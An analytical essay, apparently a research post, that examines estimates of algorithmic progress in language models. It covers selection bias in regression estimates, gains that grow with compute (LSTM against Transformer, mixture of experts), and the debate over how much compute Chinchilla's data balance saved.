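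In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that these estimates are probably biased. They rely on a formula in which all developers in a given year, from frontier companies to university groups, have equally good algorithms. In reality, developers' algorithms differ in quality, and developers decide how much to scale partly based on how good their algorithms are.

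The resulting error can be in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to data, so it overstates β and understates algorithmic progress. If a developer with better methods can stay ahead with less data, the error is reversed. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact sizes of these errors depend on how much he let quality vary.

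Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the real study overstates the rate of progress. Researchers who trained models of different sizes with a fixed method estimated β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the study overstates it about ninefold. If the exponential rate is divided by nine, the compute requirement halves every six years instead of every 8 months, and falls by about 11% a year instead of by a factor of three.

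Whitfill's general argument is sound, but his ninefold figure does not hold up well as an estimate because it changes β without changing β_year. In his simplified model, the records fix the total yearly fall in loss, so attributing more of that fall to dataset growth leaves less to attribute to the calendar year. With β at 0.37, β_year would reach zero if datasets grew by only about 12% a year. They grew far faster, so if selection alone explained the gap between the two exponents, algorithms would have gotten worse. Something else must explain much of the gap, and Whitfill says there could be many reasons. The reason Ho and colleagues give is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where it is hard to tell a steep scaling law from a shallow one.

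More records of the same kind would not remove the bias, because developers would still have chosen their own scale. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign the compute or the algorithm at random. Failing that, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute developers had without affecting the quality of their methods.

### Current estimates and what they cover

Ho, first author on the 2024 study, accepted much of this criticism in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, calling Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Even so, he raised his best guess for the yearly rate. He now thinks the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he adds that his number might change from one day to the next.

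The guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, while the 2024 study measured only pretraining. Ho also relies on several later estimates, including one of threefold a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2026 | Core learning methods since 2018, without the transformer or the 2022 correction | about 1.3 | none given |
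| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Amodei, 2025 | Methods and efficient use of hardware | about 4 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, judged by benchmarks | 6 | 2–50 across model families |
| Epoch AI essay, 2026 | All training, including post-training | about 10 | 2–50 |

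Much of the disagreement in the table is about scope. Byrnes's 1.3 and Ho's 10 could both be right, because better data and post-training could make up the difference. Averaging the rows would be a mistake, and so would putting Ho's 10 into a model that already counts post-training separately.

The case for "several times a year" rests mainly on agreement among methods. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw on similar records and, as Ho acknowledges, share many weaknesses. He also cites a direct comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model with about the same training compute and a much higher MMLU score. Using the scores of other GPT models, he and a co-author estimated a gain of two- to fivefold a year. This comparison avoids the selection problem in the regression, but it covers only two models and one test, and developers may have prepared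 the newer model better for such tests.

The tenfold total is less well supported than the threefold for pretraining, because developers publish too little about post-training compute to fit a trend. Anthropic estimates threefold a year for post-training. Multiplying that by threefold for pretraining gives ninefold, which is close to Ho's total, but the company called its estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

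Ho finds his own estimate, a tenfold efficiency gain each year, hard to reconcile with the history of new methods. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't differ nearly that much. He attributes most of the gap to better data and to a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

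## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

A few inventions could explain a large difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 if they save more compute in larger runs. The yearly estimates so far apply one factor to every developer, regardless of how many chips it uses. But if a method's advantage grows with compute, labs that keep the same method and buy more chips each year will seem to be improving their algorithms.

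### The gain as a function of compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT replace the single compute-equivalent gain (CEG) with a function of compute, f(C). If an older algorithm needs compute C to reach a given loss, the newer one needs C/f(C). For a scale-invariant improvement, f is constant.

The shape of f follows from the scaling laws of the two methods. Suppose that under both methods the part of the loss that training can remove, L − E, falls as a power of compute:

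Old method: L − E = P × C^(−a)

New method: L − E = Q × C^(−b)

P and Q are constants, and b is larger than a, so the new method's loss falls faster. Let X be the compute that the new method needs to match the old method at C. Setting the two losses equal gives

Q × X^(−b) = P × C^(−a), so X = (Q/P)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

and the gain is

f(C) = C/X = (P/Q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant. If b is larger, the gain rises with compute for as long as both power laws hold. For example, let a be 0.05 and b be 0.10, and let the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP:

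| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 |

Going from the first row to the last takes more compute but no new invention. A researcher who tested the new method at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have found it useless.

The size of the gain also depends on which method's compute we start from. A developer who uses 10¹⁸ FLOP with the old method could get the same result from the new one with a tenth as much compute. But matching what the new method achieves with 10¹⁸ FLOP would take 100 times as much compute with the old one. As a function of the new method's compute, the gain grows as C^(b/a − 1), which is always faster than it grows as a function of the old method's compute.

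Tests that match an old model's performance, such as Hernandez and Brown's, measure the gain from new methods at the old model's small compute budgets, so they can miss most of the gain the same methods give a lab training at the frontier.

### Testing small changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first tested the small changes that have accumulated in the standard recipe for language models. In a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time for an alternative, a method called ablation. For each version, they tried several learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

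| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes gives a gain of less than a factor of 2, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their individual gains. The MIT group found a combined gain of 7.9 when they compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from the change of architecture, had predicted 21.7. They explain the gap by saying that the parts of a recipe suit each other. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern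 car than in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 7.9 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 5.9. For four changes developers made to Transformers after 2017, the fitted curves give a combined gain of 1.33 and the individual curves give 2.7, against a prediction of 3.55. All of these results fall short of their predictions, though the 2.7 is not far below.

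Three other improvements were hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76. The statistical study by Ho and colleagues implied 22,000, 290 times as much.

### Training LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

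An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what it has read. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. To test whether the gap between them widens with scale, the MIT group trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text. The Transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The group also trained an early-style Transformer with the four post-2017 changes reversed.

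For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. They then took the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted 1.9 to account for the unpredictable part of the text, and fitted a power law to the rest.

| Design | Exponent | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
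| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the modern Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had attributed a 60-fold gain to the same change.

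The two Transformers have almost the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later changes as scale-invariant. They reach the same conclusion about the choice of optimiser from a separate set of runs. However, if the small difference between the exponents is real, it would add a factor of about 1.9 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP, which is more than the 1.33 that the four changes contribute.

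### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

The compute of notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year and had reached roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by 2023, though the largest models used more. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combined them with the smaller gains, which they scaled down because the components overlap.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
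|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The gain from a better balance also changes with scale. The first two rows together account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the study by Ho and colleagues. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, which might come from better data, small innovations that nobody tested, or an error in the exponents.

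Earlier versions of the paper gave a total of 6,930, and the abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML still gives that figure. The total has since halved, but the scale-dependent share has stayed close to 90%, so the share is the more robust result.

The 88% figure is also easy to misread because it includes the whole gain from the Transformer, even the part available before the large runs of recent years. When model size and data are well balanced, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises from a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute to about 1,300 at 2023 compute. Only this 17-fold increase, roughly 35% of the total log gain, depended on bigger runs after 2017.

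Forethought makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version. With historical growth in compute, efficiency improves by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improves by a factor of 155, and its doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. On a log scale, the gain at fixed compute is half as large. But nearly all of it comes from a single change, the replacement of the LSTM, so it doesn't reflect a steady flow of discoveries that would continue at fixed compute.

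The same calculation implies that developers have benefited unequally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a compute budget within reach of a student. Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, would have delivered a 32-fold gain over ten years. A company at the 2023 budget gained a factor of thousands from the same published ideas.

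### The choice of reference algorithm

A hypothetical lab trains a new model every year with 4.1 times the compute of the last one and never changes its method. It uses a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues assume to be worth a constant factor of 2 over an ordinary (dense) Transformer.

Every model in the series has a CEG of 2 when measured against dense Transformers, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is 0% a year. The CEG measured against LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because each model is larger than the last and the LSTM falls further behind as size increases. The formula for the gain gives similar rates. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rounded exponents give 59% for the early Transformer and 73% for the modern one.

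Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how quickly the LSTM becomes a worse choice, and the 0% is how much the lab has improved its method since last year. The 63% is nearly useless for judging whether researchers are still finding better methods, because it could continue for decades after they had stopped.

A statistical study can inadvertently make the first kind of measurement, even if it names no reference algorithm. The formula that Ho and colleagues prefer has no term for newer models following a steeper line. If they do follow one, the formula counts part of the effect as a yearly rate of progress, because newer models are also larger. Anson Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that such statistical approaches tend to assume there is no scale dependence.

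The gain also depends on which model's budget is held fixed. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves for the LSTM and the early Transformer give a gain of about 1,400 if that is the Transformer's budget, but only about 230 if it is the LSTM's. The 2023 total of 3,360 fits the first reading, which measures how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a model that somebody might have built. Nobody would train an LSTM at that size, so the 230-fold saving has less practical meaning, but the formal definition of f(C) gives the smaller number.

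### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The MIT group ran their final experiments on eight V100 chips over three days and used the results to describe models that needed thousands of chips. Ho points out that the LSTM runs in the version he read stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. A trend that looks straight on a logarithmic chart can bend over that distance, so the finding that gains depend on scale may not hold at every scale.

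Even if the lines are straight, small errors in their slopes cause large errors in the total. The exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer differ by 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that gap by a quarter in each direction and kept the losses they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slope without fixing the curve to any measured point, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million, but this range is less informative because it contradicts the losses they observed.

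They defend their result by pointing out that the fits are very close, with errors on the exponents of at most 0.001, and that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every scenario they tried. The close fits are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that the line describes these runs well but reveal little about how other training settings or other data would change its slope. Another group that used the same tokenizer found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 for Transformers, which agrees well with 0.093. But Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text.

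The whole result depends on the difference between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's, and there is less outside evidence for the LSTM's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. They tuned the LSTM's learning rate in the same way as the Transformer's, dropped a regularisation technique that was hurting the LSTM, and checked that one layer worked better than two. They still concede that a thorough search of settings at every size might narrow the gap. Similarly, plain gradient descent long seemed unsuited to Transformers, until researchers found settings that made it perform nearly as well as Adam, the usual optimiser.

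The training set-up also differed between the two models. The LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens, as in older practice, while the Transformer could learn from the full 128-token passage. Some of the difference in slope may therefore come from the training set-up rather than the architectures. On the other hand, 128 tokens is very short by current standards, and longer passages would probably have favoured the Transformer.

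The experiments didn't test better data, so the total of 3,360 excludes it. The paper cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while a factor of 10 was claimed for the newest. Better data could also change the slope of a scaling law, which would make its gains scale-dependent. Ho sees a limit to the scale-dependence explanation because models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Methods that need larger runs to show their value can't account for that improvement.

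He nevertheless gives the MIT result "quite a bit of weight", partly because other researchers had already found that some architectures scale better than others. That seems right for the direction of the effect, since there is good evidence that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute, at least over the range the group tested. But the evidence for any particular factor at 10²² FLOP is poor. The low estimate of post-2018 progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is not independent evidence, because Byrnes took most of his material on core methods from the MIT paper.

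### An earlier sorting of methods

Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago had suggested a few months earlier that the big transitions might be the ones that depend on scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they compare each new method with its predecessor at a baseline amount of compute and at a larger amount. They call a method compute-independent if the gain is similar at both, and compute-dependent if the gain is small or negative at the baseline but large with more compute.

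They sorted seven methods, mostly on the basis of published results:

| Method | Estimated CEG | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token consults only some earlier ones) | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model answers) | 1 | Dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | Independent |
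| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 1 | Independent |

The figure for the Transformer comes from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for English-to-French translation had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a basic Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. A larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to perform about as well as a group of older models that had needed 1.2 × 10²¹, about 52 times as much. Each ratio compares models at a single level of performance, so neither shows whether the gain grows with compute. To judge whether it does, Sanderson and colleagues rely on the observation that Transformers have a large overhead that is worthwhile only at large scales, and on a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. In the MIT runs on text, however, the Transformer was already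 well ahead at the smallest compute budgets.

This table lists methods as "dependent" for different reasons. Multi-query attention is included because it makes large models more efficient to run, though it has no effect on training efficiency. Sparse attention is included because very long texts demand a lot of compute. These are good reasons to expect a method to matter more as models grow, but they don't establish that its training CEG rises.

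The Chicago group then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps per run. They calculated the CEG by dividing the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed.

| Method | CEG at 50 million | CEG at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
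| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as support for their division of methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent. The two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one, while layer normalisation and rotary encoding helped both. But the combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by nearly half when the model doubled in size. Taken at face value, this means that these methods also depend on scale, but their benefit shrinks as models grow. The two model sizes were close together and training stopped long before the models had finished learning, so the experiment can't establish whether the division is correct.

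The reported results also contain a discrepancy. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, that should give a CEG above 1, but the paper reports 0.96. The experiments are best treated as an illustration of the idea, and the MIT scaling runs as the first real test of it for language models.

In his summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the Chicago co-authors, adds that dependence is a matter of degree. He puts the compute-dependent share of all historical gains at perhaps 99%, but doesn't give the calculation. Multiplying the midpoints in the table of seven methods and taking logarithms gives a share of about 88%. This matches the MIT figure only by coincidence, since the two lists differ and the Chicago total assumes that gains multiply.

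### Mixture of experts

The estimate for mixture of experts is the most likely to change. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters without a matching increase in operations per token.

Gundlach and colleagues found such models hard to train at small sizes and used a constant factor of 2 from the literature. Several of the studies they consulted support this figure. One reports slightly less than 2, and another found that a dense model needs roughly twice the compute to perform as well. They set aside a study with larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute.

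Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of 7 to 11. The 7 comes from a Google experiment that held the operations per token equal. The 11 is the ratio of the chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (30.84 million) to those used for DeepSeek-V3 (2.788 million). That ratio is a poor measure of one method because it includes every other difference between the two companies' recipes and chips.

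Work on how the gain scales poses the more serious challenge. Forethought cites two papers that fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models. One estimates a gain of 7 over dense models at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. The estimates differ widely, but both contradict a constant factor of 2.

Replacing the 2 with 7 in the MIT calculation would raise the total at 2023 compute from 3,360 to about 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. This assumes that the gains multiply, and the ablations are a reason to doubt that they do. The current version of the paper acknowledges that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale, but says they fall outside the period it covers, which ends in 2023.

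If the gain grew with compute, the models from our example lab, which never changes its method, would no longer show 0% progress against dense Transformers, because the dense design would fall behind as runs got larger, just as the LSTM did. To get a rate of zero, we would have to measure the lab's models against the mixture-of-experts recipe it uses.

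## Simple ideas that become useful only with more compute

The Transformer was a new design, so most people would call it an algorithmic advance even though much of its advantage came from larger training runs. Old or obvious ideas are harder to classify, such as training a model on more text, or asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If such an idea helps only when compute is plentiful, one could reasonably attribute the gain to either algorithms or compute.

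### The argument over Chinchilla

In June 2023, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* that better methods had overtaken growth in compute. One of his examples was Chinchilla, a language model that Google's AI lab DeepMind trained with roughly the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better. Wentworth guessed that the change was worth at least a factor of 4 in compute. He also counted recent progress in prompting and fine-tuning as algorithmic, because it gets better results by "using the same amount of compute differently".

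A commenter on the post disagreed about Chinchilla, writing that a scaling law could technically be called an algorithm, but that the model was better because DeepMind had scaled up the data, and model size is only one aspect of scale. One reply was that scaling up the data wasn't algorithmic progress, but knowing that it would help was. The next objection was that the idea was trivial, and that compute was still the key factor because a developer who has the compute to try something tries it. The response was that it didn't matter whether the idea was trivial, because DeepMind had improved the model without using more compute.

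The objector then distinguished trivial ideas "enabled by greater compute" from novel ideas that would have worked at earlier levels of compute. In the final reply, the respondent accepted this distinction but held that, for the purposes of the post, capability had risen without more compute. Anyone who disliked the word "algorithmic", the respondent added, could call the two categories of progress "compute" and "non-compute".

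"Non-compute" is a more accurate name for the residual, but renaming it doesn't show whether the gain would have existed with less compute, which was the objector's concern.

Trivial and novel ideas alike can work at small scale or only at large scale, but the objector treated novelty and the scale required as one property. The Transformer was novel, yet much of its advantage appeared only in large runs. The objector's example of a novel idea was tree of thought, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning before it answers. It is doubtful that this would have worked earlier, because a weak model gains little from exploring its own bad reasoning.

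The argument that knowing what to scale is itself algorithmic progress is too broad, because it would make nearly all growth in compute algorithmic progress too. OpenAI, for example, had to know that a much larger model would be better before it paid to train GPT-3. Chinchilla differs from GPT-3 in that it improved on a model with about the same budget.

### How much compute Chinchilla saved

The size of Chinchilla's gain follows from the scaling law that DeepMind fitted before training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and arrived at

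L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion training tokens (D), the size term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251. About 83% of the reducible loss therefore came from training on too little text. The table applies the formula to four models of the period, with compute estimated as 6 × N × D.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
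|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.993 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 |

MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, used 70% more compute than Gopher, and its predicted loss was about 0.003 lower. Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, and its loss was 0.057 lower.

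To express this as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), we need to know how developers would otherwise have spent a larger budget. The standard guide was a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, under which parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. If we multiply Gopher's compute by k and follow that rule, the removable part of the loss matches Chinchilla's when

0.0521 × k^(−0.2482) + 0.2511 × k^(−0.0756) = 0.2466

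The solution is k ≈ 7.7. The scaled-up Gopher would have about 1.24 trillion parameters and 520 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about 1.17 times as much compute as Gopher, so its CEG is 7.7/1.17, or about 6.6.

The saving is smaller when measured at Gopher's loss. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters and half its tokens has a predicted loss of 1.994, almost the same as Gopher's, but Gopher used 3.4 times as much compute. Wentworth's guess of "at least" 4 falls between the two figures.

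Many developers at the time did not follow even Kaplan's rule. They made models larger but kept the training text at about 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, an infinitely large model trained on that much text would still have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. The CEG relative to that practice is therefore undefined, because no amount of compute spent on larger models would match Chinchilla's loss.

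These figures depend heavily on the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed DeepMind's data and refitted the same formula. With the new constants, the scaled-up Gopher needs about 3 times its original compute instead of 7.7, and a model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla if it were about eight times the size of Gopher. A commenter on Wentworth's post who also used a corrected formula put the gain at only 1.6 to 2 times for models of the time. I think a gain of a few times is better supported than 7.7, which comes from one published formula.

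The direction of the effect is fairly clear. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Some of that difference came from changes unrelated to the balance between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to the AdamW optimiser and kept a more precise copy of the model's parameters during training, and these changes clearly helped in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. The calculation above leaves them out because it applies one formula to both models.

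### Why the gain vanishes in small runs

Kaplan's rule was reasonable at the sizes his group tested. Most of their models were far smaller than Gopher, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters. The problems came from extending the rule to larger models. For each tenfold increase in compute, it calls for a model more than five times larger but less than twice as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter falls by nearly a factor of 3. DeepMind's experiments favoured increasing model size and text by about the same factor, 3.2.

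*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs Kaplan's rule and derives how the gain from replacing it with DeepMind's rule depends on compute. The values below come from the paper's formulas.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 23 | 1.0 |
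| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.3 | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same model, so replacing one with the other saves nothing. The gap widens with compute because one rule gets steadily further from the best balance.

The reconstruction may exaggerate the drift. It gives 7.7 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP, but Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Kaplan's rule gives 4.68 billion, which reduces the gain to about 1.3. DeepMind tested this case by training models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with 10²¹ FLOP each, and the smaller one performed better. The reconstructed rule would also have given Gopher about 720 billion parameters, many more than DeepMind chose.

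Balancing model size against data helps even in small runs. Suppose a developer with 10¹⁹ FLOP had copied Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter. By DeepMind's formula, a well-balanced model would have matched the result with 2.4 times less compute. The gain over Kaplan's rule vanishes at that scale only because Kaplan's rule already gets the balance right there.

DeepMind also didn't need a run as large as Gopher to find the error. One of its three methods used nine compute budgets, and the largest, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, was about 1/190 of Gopher's. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* cites the Chinchilla scaling laws as an example of research that consists mostly of small experiments.

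Part of the correction came from a better procedure. Developers shrink the training steps during a run, on a schedule that should end when training ends. Kaplan's group used one schedule for all models and took readings partway through, when the steps were still large and the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This distorted the comparison between short and long runs and contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mostly into model size. A careful group could have fixed that in 2020. But Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best balance shifts gradually as models grow, which is hard to see without some fairly large models.

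Developers have since deliberately moved away from the Chinchilla balance of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many models are now trained on far more text so that they can be small and cheap to run. This would look like a step backwards if judged only by loss per unit of training compute.

### Four tests that give different answers

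The people arguing about Chinchilla were applying different tests without separating them. At least four are in use:

- **Fixed compute:** does capability rise when training compute stays the same?
- **Earlier compute:** would the idea have worked with the compute available some years before?
- **Novelty:** was the idea new?
- **Discovery:** would anyone have tried it without the extra compute?

OpenAI kept nearly the same design from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but raised the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The larger model was much better at picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

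Sampling and voting means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each try, the majority of 101 tries is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so voting makes a poor model worse. Real questions usually have many wrong answers, and voting can help a model that is right less than half the time if its mistakes are spread among them. But it does little for a model that is hardly ever right. Voting was therefore of little use until training runs were large enough to produce models that often solved hard problems.

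Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, which takes far fewer parameters than learning separate detectors for each position. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one on about 7,000 small images of handwritten digits from American zip codes, and it classified them accurately. In 2012, AlexNet used the same method on 1.2 million photographs, with a much larger network running on two graphics chips.

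The answers in this table are the author's own judgements, not findings from the literature.

| Idea | Better at fixed training compute? | Useful at earlier compute? | New? | Tried without the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's balance | Yes | Not at 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with Kaplan's rule | The rule, but not the technique | Kaplan's group studied the question in 2020 |
| Larger model, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | No | No | No | No |
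| Sampling and voting | Yes, but each answer costs more | Little, with weak models | No | Probably |
| Convolutional networks in 2012 | Yes | On digits, not on large collections of photographs | No | Yes, in 1989 |

Only the step to GPT-3 gets the same result on every test, and it counts as compute-driven progress. The other three ideas pass the fixed-compute test, so by the usual convention they are algorithmic progress. But they do much worse on the tests for earlier compute and novelty.

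The "yes" for voting also depends on counting only training compute. With 101 tries, the developer uses about 101 times as much inference compute on each question. If the compute budget covered both training and inference, the developer would have to use less compute elsewhere to allow for the votes, and the answer could be yes or no.

Novelty is the least useful of the four for measuring progress, though it seems to have driven much of the argument under Wentworth's post. A discovery that looks obvious afterwards saves just as much compute. But novelty does affect what we can infer about future progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the change to Chinchilla's balance as the correction of a single mistaken setting, and a field can't count on a steady supply of large mistakes to correct. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argued that developers get this boost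 only once, and received the reply that every algorithmic improvement is a one-time boost. That is true of each improvement alone, but developers can't keep correcting one setting the way they can keep finding new designs.

The discovery column is evidence against the claim that people try trivial ideas because they have the compute. Researchers had studied the balance between size and data, and had built convolutional networks, well before the results that made each famous. They lacked a run large enough to show how much each idea helped. I don't think this settles the matter, because the table can't include ideas that nobody tried. A researcher with a small budget might also have tested a method that helps only at scale, and dropped it.

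### Dividing credit for a method that does nothing alone

The earlier example of Shapley attribution, which averages each input's contribution over every order of adding them, involved a method that helped a little at the old level of compute. In the limiting case, the method adds nothing there:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 40 | 40 |
| More compute | 60 | 85 |

If compute is increased first, it adds 20 points and the method then adds 25. If the method is introduced first, it adds nothing and the extra compute then adds 45. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributes (20 + 45)/2 = 32.5 points and the method contributes (0 + 25)/2 = 12.5.

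The method's 12.5 points are the average of the 0 points it adds by itself and the 25 points it adds when the compute is already available. Someone who attributes the gain to compute can object to crediting a method that adds nothing by itself, but a developer who already had the compute would lose 25 points without it.

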